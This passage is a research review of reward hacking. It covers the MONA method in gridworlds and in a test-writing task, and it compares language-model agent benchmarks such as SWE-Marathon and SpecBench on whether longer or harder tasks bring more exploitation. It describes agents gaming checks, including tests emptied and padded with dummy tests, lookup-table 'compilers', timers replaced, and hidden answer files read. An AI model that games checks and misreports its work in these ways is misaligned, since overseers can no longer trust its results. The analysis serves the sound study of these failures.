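The most direct evidence about the horizon comes from Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, so the episode ends when a camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row detects a box entering the hole. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. A separate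 score for the intended objective gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

Over a full episode, the exploit earns more than the intended route whenever there is time for it. The second box adds 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, so the extra steps would cancel the gain only if there were at least 100 of them. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the exploit takes 25, the intended route earns 0.92 and the exploit earns 1.75. An agent that looks 10 steps ahead from the start would count the reward for the first box but not the reward for the second.

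Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy by value iteration, which repeats the update

$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the value of state $s$ at step $t$, and $s'$ is the next state. The values start at zero, so the first update gives the best reward available within one step, the second gives the best total over two steps, and so on. Stopping after $M$ updates produces an agent with a horizon of exactly $M$ steps. The experiments varied $M$ from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning).

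The approval for each state was the return that the best policy for the intended objective would earn from that state. Some experiments added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer.

The agent either failed at the task, did it as intended or exploited the reward. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, and exploitation became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at an intermediate horizon it could still do so without exploiting. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it exploited less than one with very noisy approval. The change from one behaviour to another is gradual, because at the same horizon an agent might exploit from some starting positions and not from others.

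Two further experiments changed the length of the routes. On larger grids, the intended behaviour and the exploit both took more steps and so needed a longer horizon, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The other experiment used four partly transparent boxes and varied whether blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes the exploit needed, the further ahead the agent could look without exploiting, which supports the explanation in terms of timing.

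In this environment, the safe horizons are long enough to reach the honest reward but too short to reach the exploit's reward. Designers of a real task seldom know how long the shortest exploit is, so they cannot tell where this range ends. There may also be no safe horizon, for example if the exploit is shorter than the honest route and approval does not make up the difference.

Value iteration uses complete knowledge of the environment, so the agent doesn't have to discover the exploit. The experiment therefore isolates how the horizon affects which behaviour earns the most reward. To test agents that do have to explore, Farquhar and colleagues trained small neural networks with proximal policy optimisation, averaging over 10 trials of each method. The agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to behave as intended under MONA.

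In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always exploited. The policy unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, with similar results in all three trials. MONA can therefore remove an exploit that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from finding it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports that ordinary training ended with exploitation in 91.5 percent of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. MONA ended with exploitation in 0 percent and the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. These figures come from data that the original researchers released, so they are a check on the published result and not an independent replication.

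Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of exploitation, and Heath used the difference between them as the approval. The best of these agents never exploited, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. The absence of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, since an agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two.

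### Exploits that pay at once

Shortening the horizon does not help prevent exploitation when the exploit is a single action. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot to clean four dirty cells. The robot earned a reward of 1 each time a sensor stopped registering a cell as dirty. It could do this by covering the dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and carrying it to a bin, one load at a time. The robot, trained with a discount factor of 0.95, covered two cells and delivered nothing to the bin.

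Covering all four cells earns the same total reward as cleaning them, but sooner. Cleaning is therefore not the better choice at any discount factor, and without discounting it is at best equal. Osei did not vary the discount factor, but the calculation shows that changing the horizon would not have fixed this reward.

Language models can show the same pattern. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations, in which the model continues from its own earlier replies. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. Some of the exploits were also the same, such as asking several questions at once and presenting questions as a choice between options. If such a reply raises the score immediately, the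 model can learn to produce it without taking later turns into account.

### A model that writes its own tests

In the two-step task, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write tests and then a program for short programming problems. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the model's ten tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program.

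A made-up example shows why the horizon matters here. Thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8. An honest 200-character program passes 90 percent of the thorough tests, and a 40-character program that always returns the same value passes all the trivial ones.

| | Thorough tests, honest program | Trivial tests, constant program |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for program | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
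| Total | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares total rewards and favours trivial tests. MONA uses the same rewards but compares only those at the first step, where thorough tests earn 0.09 and trivial tests earn 0.08, so it favours thorough tests.

Over ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward, but its programs did worse than MONA's on a separate set of high-quality tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was still writing correct programs, but its tests had already become narrower. For a problem about capitalising words in a sentence, for example, it tested only single words and an empty string. After about 500 steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote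 programs that always returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list.

The penalty for long programs probably made this exploit more attractive. The penalty was meant to discourage a different exploit, in which the program recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Typical programs lost between 0.2 and 1 to the penalty, so a model could lose much less by writing tests that a very short program would pass. In the made-up example, removing the penalty would reduce the exploit's advantage from 0.41 to 0.09.

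Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, why MONA avoids trivial tests at all. Such tests are correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would give them full marks, and nothing would steer the model towards thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rater probably also gave more comprehensive tests higher scores, although it was not instructed to. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, but he expected that the model would still start out writing reasonable tests and that training would not push it away from them.

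This exchange shows that the result depends heavily on the rater and on the model's initial habits. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing an exploit, but if preparing one earns as much at the first step as honest work, training favors neither. However, the rater had the same slight preference in ordinary training, where it did not outweigh the later reward. The comparison therefore still shows that shortening the horizon caused the difference in results.

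Another limitation is that the researchers told Gemini it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because it already solved such problems well and they wanted to leave room for improvement. They believe this prompt affected which behaviours the model explored. The experiment therefore shows that long-horizon training can produce this exploit, but gives little idea of how often it would do so under a normal prompt.

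### When a longer horizon is not enough

A longer horizon may make an exploit the most rewarding option without the agent settling on it. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a series of auctions between two agents. An agent that won an item earned the difference between the item's value to it and the price. Within an episode, each agent valued the item more than the other did in half the auctions. Both could have earned more by taking turns to win at a very low price than by bidding against each other.

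The researchers expected agents trained on the whole series to learn this, and agents trained on one auction at a time to keep competing. The agents trained on the whole series did try to coordinate. Some hinted at their limits in messages, and others opened with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit or 0.01 to signal a low one. But they still bid up to their limits, as the agents trained on one auction at a time did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that long episodes and simultaneous updates to two agents made learning difficult, and they treat the experiment as inconclusive.

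How training divides credit among steps is separate from how far ahead the agent looks. Çağatan and Zhao compared group relative policy optimisation, which assigns credit to whole episodes, with a variant that assigns finer credit to individual steps. The variant made no difference in two of their text gridworlds, one with an absent supervisor and one set on an island surrounded by water. They explain that the model never tried the safe or best policy, so the finer credit had no good behaviour to reinforce.

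### What short-sighted training costs

MONA normally earns less of the training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not optimise the total. This can be an advantage when the reward is faulty, as in the programming task, but when the reward is accurate it means giving up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not have approved it.

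The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. Filan pointed out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, although they would not have thought of it. People can often judge a good plan that they could not have produced. A formal result also shows that a MONA agent, which maximises reward plus approval, does at least as well as an expert if the approval is the return that the expert would go on to earn after the agent's action. The agent chooses the best next action assuming the expert takes over afterwards, and it can always choose the action the expert would have taken.

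For the same reason, approval must not follow the training reward too closely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the return of the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is best over the whole episode. But if the reward contains a loophole, that policy exploits it. In Camera Dropbox, such an approval would be high for pushing a box in front of the camera, because two rewards usually follow, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would still learn the whole exploit.

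Approval is safest when overseers judge whether an action would help them do the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. If they instead judge how useful the action seems, without observing what follows, the agent can use more strategies. At the other extreme, if they play out the episode and give the final reward as approval, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger arises when an overseer understands enough about a plan to predict that it will score well, but not enough to see that it will do so by cheating. A prediction market might lead to such a plan being approved, because some traders could foresee the high score without anyone objecting to how the agent gets it.

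Designers also have to choose the size of a step. If one step is a whole program, the agent can fit an elaborate exploit into it. For example, the model could still write code that recognised each test input. Lindner said this sometimes happened, though more often under ordinary training. Smaller steps leave less room for such exploits, but the overseer must judge more actions whose purpose may not yet be clear.

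### Long-range incentives in short-sighted learners

Later rewards can affect what an agent learns even when the discount factor is set to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and it cannot see what it did before.

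| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore earns more in the long run if the discount factor is above 0.5, while an agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. Although cooperation does no harm in the game, Krueger and colleagues count it as a failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now for reward later, which the designer meant to prevent.

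Simple learners with a discount factor of 0 almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that always cooperate earn 0 per step and those that always defect earn −0.5, so selection favours cooperators even though each learner's own updates favour defection. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden while the learner acts as if it were absent, and say that changing the training method can reveal it.

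Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed even without a population. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent tends to repeat an action for a while, so its estimate for defecting comes mostly from stretches of defection, which earn −0.5 per step, and its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from stretches of cooperation, which earn 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

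Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. If they choose by total reward over long episodes, they might select a version that prepares exploits, even though MONA gave it no credit for doing so during training. The risk may be small, because choosing once among a few models is much weaker selection than the repeated copying in these experiments.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of any investment. This reduced cooperation in the game to close to the level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with ten learners and selection after every step. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news service, where recommending an article increased users' interest in its topic and could drive other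 users away. Population-based training improved the accuracy of recommendations sooner in this simulation, but it also changed users' interests faster and more.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared horizons more directly, again with simulated users. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-term engagement. They measured how far each moved users' preferences from where random recommendations would have led them. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one. But the short-sighted recommender also pushed users towards the same narrow set of preferences, and did 40 percent worse than a recommender with an explicit penalty for such shifts. Recommendations changed users' preferences even when training gave the recommender no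 credit for changing them.

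## Do language-model agents exploit more on longer tasks?

In most available measurements, language-model agents exploit more on longer tasks. But length may not be the reason, because the longer tasks in these studies also tend to have less thorough checks, more opportunities to cheat, or more work that the agent can't do.

Nearly all of these measurements show only how already-trained models respond to longer tasks, not what models would learn from training on longer tasks or with a longer optimisation horizon.

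The share of tasks with at least one exploit would rise with task length even if the agent were equally likely to exploit at every step, because each extra step is another chance to exploit. With an independent chance of 2 percent at each step, about 10 percent of five-step tasks and 64 percent of 50-step tasks would contain at least one exploit. To show that longer tasks make an agent more inclined to exploit, a study has to find a steeper rise than this.

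### Chains of tasks

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, by Thaman, has four families of tasks: preparing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered pieces. Each family has six steps. The agent can use a command line, Python and files, but not the internet. The prompt does not mention cheating or monitoring.

A step can stand alone or belong to a chain, where later steps need the results of earlier ones. In a three-step chain from the log family, the agent finds the time window when something went wrong, extracts the IDs of certain requests in that window, and matches them to records stored elsewhere. The grader recomputes the earlier results, so it can reject forged results.

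Fixed rules search each run's log for six kinds of exploit: reading leaked answers, tampering with the scoring, skipping or faking steps, abusing the output format, special-casing the visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and confirmed 47, and found no exploits in 50 unflagged runs. Across the 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

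To study the effect of chain length, Thaman ran each model on five chains at each length from one to seven steps. Few one- or two-step chains contained an exploit. The exploit rate rose moderately up to length four, jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at length five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The rise was steeper for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning, such as o3.

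Thaman attributes the jump to step five being the first step whose result the agent cannot check. In the data family, for example, the agent can compare the files from the first four steps with a written specification, but step five concerns performance on data that the agent never sees. Only chains of five or more steps include such a step, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of a result the agent cannot check.

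This explanation fits some families better than others. In the family about speeding up a program, the grader already uses hidden tests at steps three and four. If hidden tests alone caused the jump, it should come at length three in that family, but Thaman reports it at length five in all four.

Chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating email addresses or comparing version numbers, showed the same general trend, with an average exploit rate of 2.3 percent at length five. An agent can check most of these answers itself, which suggests that hidden tests do not fully explain the trend. Thaman also ran the steps separately, which is a more direct test. If step five alone led to as many exploits as a chain of five, the unverifiable step could explain the jump by itself. Thaman breaks down the DeepSeek comparison and the model rates by family, which does not show whether this was the case.

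The samples are also very small, with only five chains per model at each length, so a single exploiting chain changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points. All 13 models together completed 65 chains of length five, so the 8.1 percent exploitation rate corresponds to about five chains, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 17 percent. Five exploiting chains spread over four families are too few to establish that the jump occurs in each family, and the levelling-off at lengths six and seven could easily be chance.

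The results also don't show a steeper rise than extra steps alone would produce. Averaged over the 13 models, the benchmark's overall exploit rate was about 4.6 percent. Most of the evaluations behind this figure apparently covered a single step, because the published confidence intervals fit about 275 evaluations per model, which matches 240 single steps plus 35 chains. If each step in a chain of five carried a 4.6 percent risk, 21 percent of the chains would contain an exploit, well above the reported 8.1 percent. This comparison is rough, because steps within a chain are not independent and some are more exploitable than others, but it gives no sign that agents became more inclined to exploit as the chain went on.

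### Larger programs

Another way to measure task length is by the size of the program the agent has to write. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

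If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden ones, the measure of exploitation is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, whatever the size of the program, but the gap $\Delta$ was larger for larger programs. In the best-known result, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in code size. This implies an increase of about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap grows too.

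Code size is a weak predictor for any single run, accounting for about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts.

The number of visible tests hardly changes with size, so larger programs also get much thinner testing.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
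|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The largest programs have about nine times as much code per visible test as the smallest, so the wider gap could come from having fewer visible tests relative to the amount of code. An experiment that added visible tests in proportion to the code might find that program size has a much smaller effect.

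A more basic problem is that the gap may not measure exploitation, because an agent can also fail to meet a specification when the task is too hard for it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap does measure exploitation because the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification would pass both sets. But suppose each hidden test combines four features, and each feature has a 10 percent chance of a fault that appears only in combination with others. An agent that made no attempt to exploit the tests would then pass every visible test and about $0.9^4$, or 66 percent, of the hidden ones, for a gap of 34 points.

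Several of the study's results suggest that much of the gap comes from inability. Weaker models passed about as many visible tests as stronger ones but fewer hidden tests, as one would expect if they were trying and falling short. Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share the information they needed. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate exploitation, although they count it in the gap.

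The agents were also shown tests that combined features. This should have closed the gap if the agents could write a working program but had lacked a reason to. It reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but barely changed it on several others and widened it by 25 points on a C compiler. On those other tasks, the agents apparently could not satisfy the harder tests, at least not in ways that carried over to the hidden ones.

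The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. An agent running OpenAI's Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program and printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A search program around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

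This example shows how longer work on a single task can favour an exploit without further training, because each attempt is another chance to produce one and selection by visible score then preserves it. Across the benchmark, the gap did not close as agents took more steps, and for the worst runs it often widened. Part of this widening is arithmetic, since a program that passes 20 percent of the visible tests cannot have a gap of more than 20 points. The gap can therefore grow as the visible score rises, even if the agent is working honestly.

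*SpecBench* is therefore good evidence that, when the number of tests stays the same, passing the visible tests is a less reliable sign of success on larger programs, but weak evidence that agents cheat more on those programs.

### Runs that last for hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 tasks that can each take an agent up to ten hours. They include building a C compiler, cloning the chat service Slack, and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in another programming language. The researchers estimate that a human expert would need between 40 and 400 hours for each task. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, most of them text that the software fed back to the model at each step. Every combination solved less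 than 30 percent of its tasks.

A language model read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Desai and colleagues count a score of at least 0.3 as an attempted exploit, which includes probing the grader or drafting a way around it. They count a score of at least 0.85 as a shipped exploit, meaning the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Of all runs, 13.8 percent included an attempt and 10.2 percent (132 runs) shipped an exploit, but none of those 132 runs earned any reward.

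The detected exploits failed more because of the benchmark's defences than because of the agents. Before releasing the benchmark, Desai and colleagues had other agents search for ways to cheat and fixed 12 exploits that those agents found. The graders also checked for tampered files, stored answers and forbidden software. An exploit that left no trace would have been counted as an honest success, so the exploitation rates are minimums. Agents lost little when an exploit failed, because honest attempts usually failed too and earned the same reward of zero.

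Attempted exploits also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Desai and colleagues regard this as one reason why long tasks encourage exploitation. The other reasons they give are that agents have hours to inspect the files around them and that elaborate grading has more parts to attack.

Two of the recorded exploits suggest different ways in which length could matter. In a run on the Kubernetes task, the size of the job prompted the exploit. After only about 25 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the honest work was infeasible and wrote a script to run after the grader had restored the original tests. The script would empty those tests and add 3,005 dummy tests, just above the 3,000 passes that the task required. Gemini 3.5 Flash did a lot of honest work on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, before it planned an exploit.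 Around step 1,505, it planned a fake validity check that would reject exactly those programs that the visible tests expected it to reject. A run limited to 1,000 steps would have ended before this exploit.

Some exploits also take many steps, so they would not be possible on short tasks. Desai and colleagues describe several that needed 30 to 40 steps or more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits have become longer and more complicated, according to several sources.

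However, *SWE-Marathon* has no short tasks for comparison, and its results suggest that among long tasks, the opportunity to exploit matters more than length. Desai and colleagues found exploitation in 81 of 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks. Agents typically used about 19 million tokens on a task that required matching up two biological networks, compared with 7.6 million for the median run across the benchmark, but none of the 61 failures on that task involved exploitation. On a task to build a Java programming tool that had to reproduce an existing tool's responses, 25 of the 61 failures involved exploitation. Exploits were generally most common on tasks that required reproducing existing software, where the agent can copy a reference or look for stored answers.

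Task length can't be measured by how long the agent worked, because an agent that exploits can stop early. When GPT-5.5 ran in Terminus 2, an open-source agent program, it used a median of 0.4 million tokens, and 57 percent of its examined failures involved exploitation. In OpenAI's own Codex, it used a median of 4.8 million tokens, and the share was 24 percent. This difference doesn't establish that exploitation decreases with length. The two programs differ in other ways, such as how they prompt the model, and the exploits themselves may have shortened the runs. Thaman and Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the length in advance, as a number of steps or the size of a reference solution.

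### Repeated games

Roth and colleagues kept the task itself the same and varied how much came before it. In their experiment, a model played ten games of the word-guessing game Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. A file containing the answer lay hidden among others that the model could open, and opening it counted as an exploit. They ran 20 such trajectories for each of three models: GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Two other models never exploited in this setting.)

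The models often played several games before their first exploit. After that, they almost always exploited again, a pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

A simpler explanation would be that some trajectories are prone to exploitation throughout. Suppose a quarter of the trajectories have an 80 percent chance of an exploit in every game, and the rest never exploit. The overall exploit rate is then 20 percent per game, but the rate after an earlier exploit is 80 percent, even though exploiting once has no effect on what the model does next. So the higher rate after a first exploit does not by itself show that one exploit leads to another.

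The timing of the first exploit counts against this explanation. If the chance of an exploit were 80 percent in every game, 99 percent of the exploit-prone trajectories would have their first exploit by the third game. A lower chance, such as 20 percent, would allow later starts, but the model would then exploit in only 20 percent of later games. A constant tendency cannot easily explain why exploits start late and then recur in almost every game, so something probably changes during the trajectory.

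The change could have causes that don't resemble addiction. Before its first exploit, the model has to search the files for the answer. Afterwards, it has the file's location in memory and can repeat the exploit with a command or two. It might have been just as willing to exploit in the first game if it had known where to look. Losing a few games could also make it more willing to search. The experiment counts any opening of the file as an exploit, so the first one might only reflect curiosity. But curiosity is unlikely to explain why the model opens the file again in game after game.

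Roth and colleagues also built a version of their games in which the prompt tells the model where the answer is. If models in that version exploited from the first game as often as models in the original version do after their first exploit, knowing the location would be enough to explain why models repeat the exploit. Another test would be to move the file before each game. If models that had found it once still searched for it every time, the first find would have changed more than their knowledge of its location.

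Repetition, whatever its cause, raises the share of games in which a model exploits as the trajectory gets longer. Suppose a model that has not yet exploited has a 5 percent chance of starting in each game, and that it exploits in every game from then on. On average, it exploits in about 10 percent of games over a three-game trajectory and about 24 percent over a ten-game one. Without repetition, the average would be 5 percent at either length. The experiment covers only one game and one exploit, but it is the clearest evidence here for an effect of length, because the individual games did not get longer or harder and the answer file was available from the start.

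### METR's evaluations

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of new AI models, found very different exploit rates for OpenAI's o3 in different sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take hours, o3 exploited in 30 percent of its runs, according to a METR report that Roth and colleagues cite. The rate across METR's whole pre-release evaluation was only about 1 to 2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. The two figures come from separate METR publications and may not cover the same runs, but a difference of at least fifteenfold is too large to be explained by how the runs were counted.

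Length alone does not explain this. The exploits that METR describes mostly targeted the scoring, and they worked because the agent's program ran alongside the code that scored it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a program that was supposed to compute running totals on a graphics processor as fast as possible. Instead, it found the reference answer that the scorer had already computed and returned that. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 replaced Python's timing functions with its own, which reported very short times. These exploits require a timer or stored answer that the program can reach, however long the task takes.

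### Differences between models

Models differ so much on the same tasks that comparing studies of different models is nearly useless for judging the effect of task length. The AI security company Gray Swan has published exploit rates for leading models in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. A rate as low as 0.8 percent requires at least about 120 runs, so Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times. But with only 25 scenarios, a few in which a model is unusually likely or unlikely to exploit could change its rate considerably.

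A low rate per task can still produce many exploits over a long period of work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If GPT-6.2 Astra met 100 of these opportunities and had a 0.8 percent chance of exploiting each, it would have a 55 percent chance of exploiting at least one. For a model with a rate of 4.1 percent, the chance would be 98 percent.

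Which of two sets of tasks leads to more cheating can also depend on the model. In *SWE-Marathon*, whose programming tasks take hours, GPT-5.5 attempted exploits in 28.5 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models on cybersecurity tasks, in which they had to find hidden strings of text by following a permitted route. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 percent of those runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Opus 4.7 thus cheated more often on the cybersecurity tasks than on the programming tasks, while GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Differences in what the two studies count may explain part of the contrast. AISI counts shortcuts and forbidden actions as cheating, and notes that the label does not necessarily imply an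 intention to deceive.

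## Do harder or more complex environments bring more exploitation?

Complexity can mean the difficulty of the intended task, the difficulty of the exploit or the size of the environment. Exploitation should increase if the intended task becomes harder, because honest attempts earn less, and decrease if the exploit becomes harder. Enlarging the environment could have either effect, because a larger environment may contain more exploits but also makes each one harder to find. Long tasks are usually hard, but short tasks can be hard too. For example, a player who has two guesses at a secret word instead of six is more likely to fail.

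Most experiments support both predictions about difficulty. There is less evidence on size, and the most direct study of it found almost no effect.

### Making honest work harder

Roth and colleagues made three of their text games harder while keeping the same exploits available. For most models and games, the share of runs with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty. Each game had five levels of difficulty. Across these levels, the number of guesses in Wordle fell from six to two, the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi rose from three to seven, and the number of random moves used to shuffle the 15-puzzle, a board of sliding tiles, rose from five to 50. Models could exploit each game through a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the rules. In Wordle, the bug filled out any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. Five models played each game ten times at each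 level, for 750 runs in total.

With only ten games per combination, a model with a true exploit rate of 30 percent would usually show a rate between 10 and 50 percent. The evidence therefore comes from the same trend appearing across several models and games rather than from any one curve.

Wordle is the clearest test because a two-guess game is shorter than a six-guess game, so the rise in exploitation can't come from having more steps to do it in. In one two-guess game, the model remarked on the limit, worked out how to use the bug with short words, and then looked for a file with the answer.

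Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes it both harder and longer. The shortest legal solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 7 for three disks and 127 for seven. The bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which reduces the minimum to $2n - 1$ moves, or 5 for three disks and 13 for seven. The exploit saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest. But a longer game gives a weak player more chances to make an illegal move by accident, which the environment would count as an exploit.

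In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman found that all 13 models had a higher share of evaluations with an exploit on the hard versions of the steps than on the standard ones. The average rose from 4.6 percent to 9.2 percent. Honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

As with longer tasks, the extra steps alone could explain some of this rise. If every tool call carried the same risk of an exploit, a model with an exploit rate of $p$ on the standard versions would have a rate of $1 - (1-p)^{23/12}$ on the hard ones. The last column of the table shows this rate for seven of the models.

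| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The extra calls would explain the whole increase for the models that exploited most. Exploitation rates rose by more than this calculation predicts for models that rarely exploited on the standard versions, which suggests that difficulty made them more inclined to exploit. But these rates are based on very few exploits, and Thaman notes that increases from near zero are not statistically significant for individual models.

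The hard versions also differ in several ways at once. They have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more hidden checks and more decoy files. Thaman says the available exploits stayed the same, but elsewhere lists decoys, along with cached answers and grading files, as material an agent could misuse, so the extra decoys may have created new exploits.

Thaman concludes that safety training suppresses exploitation only below a threshold of complexity, but an experiment with two levels of difficulty can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise.

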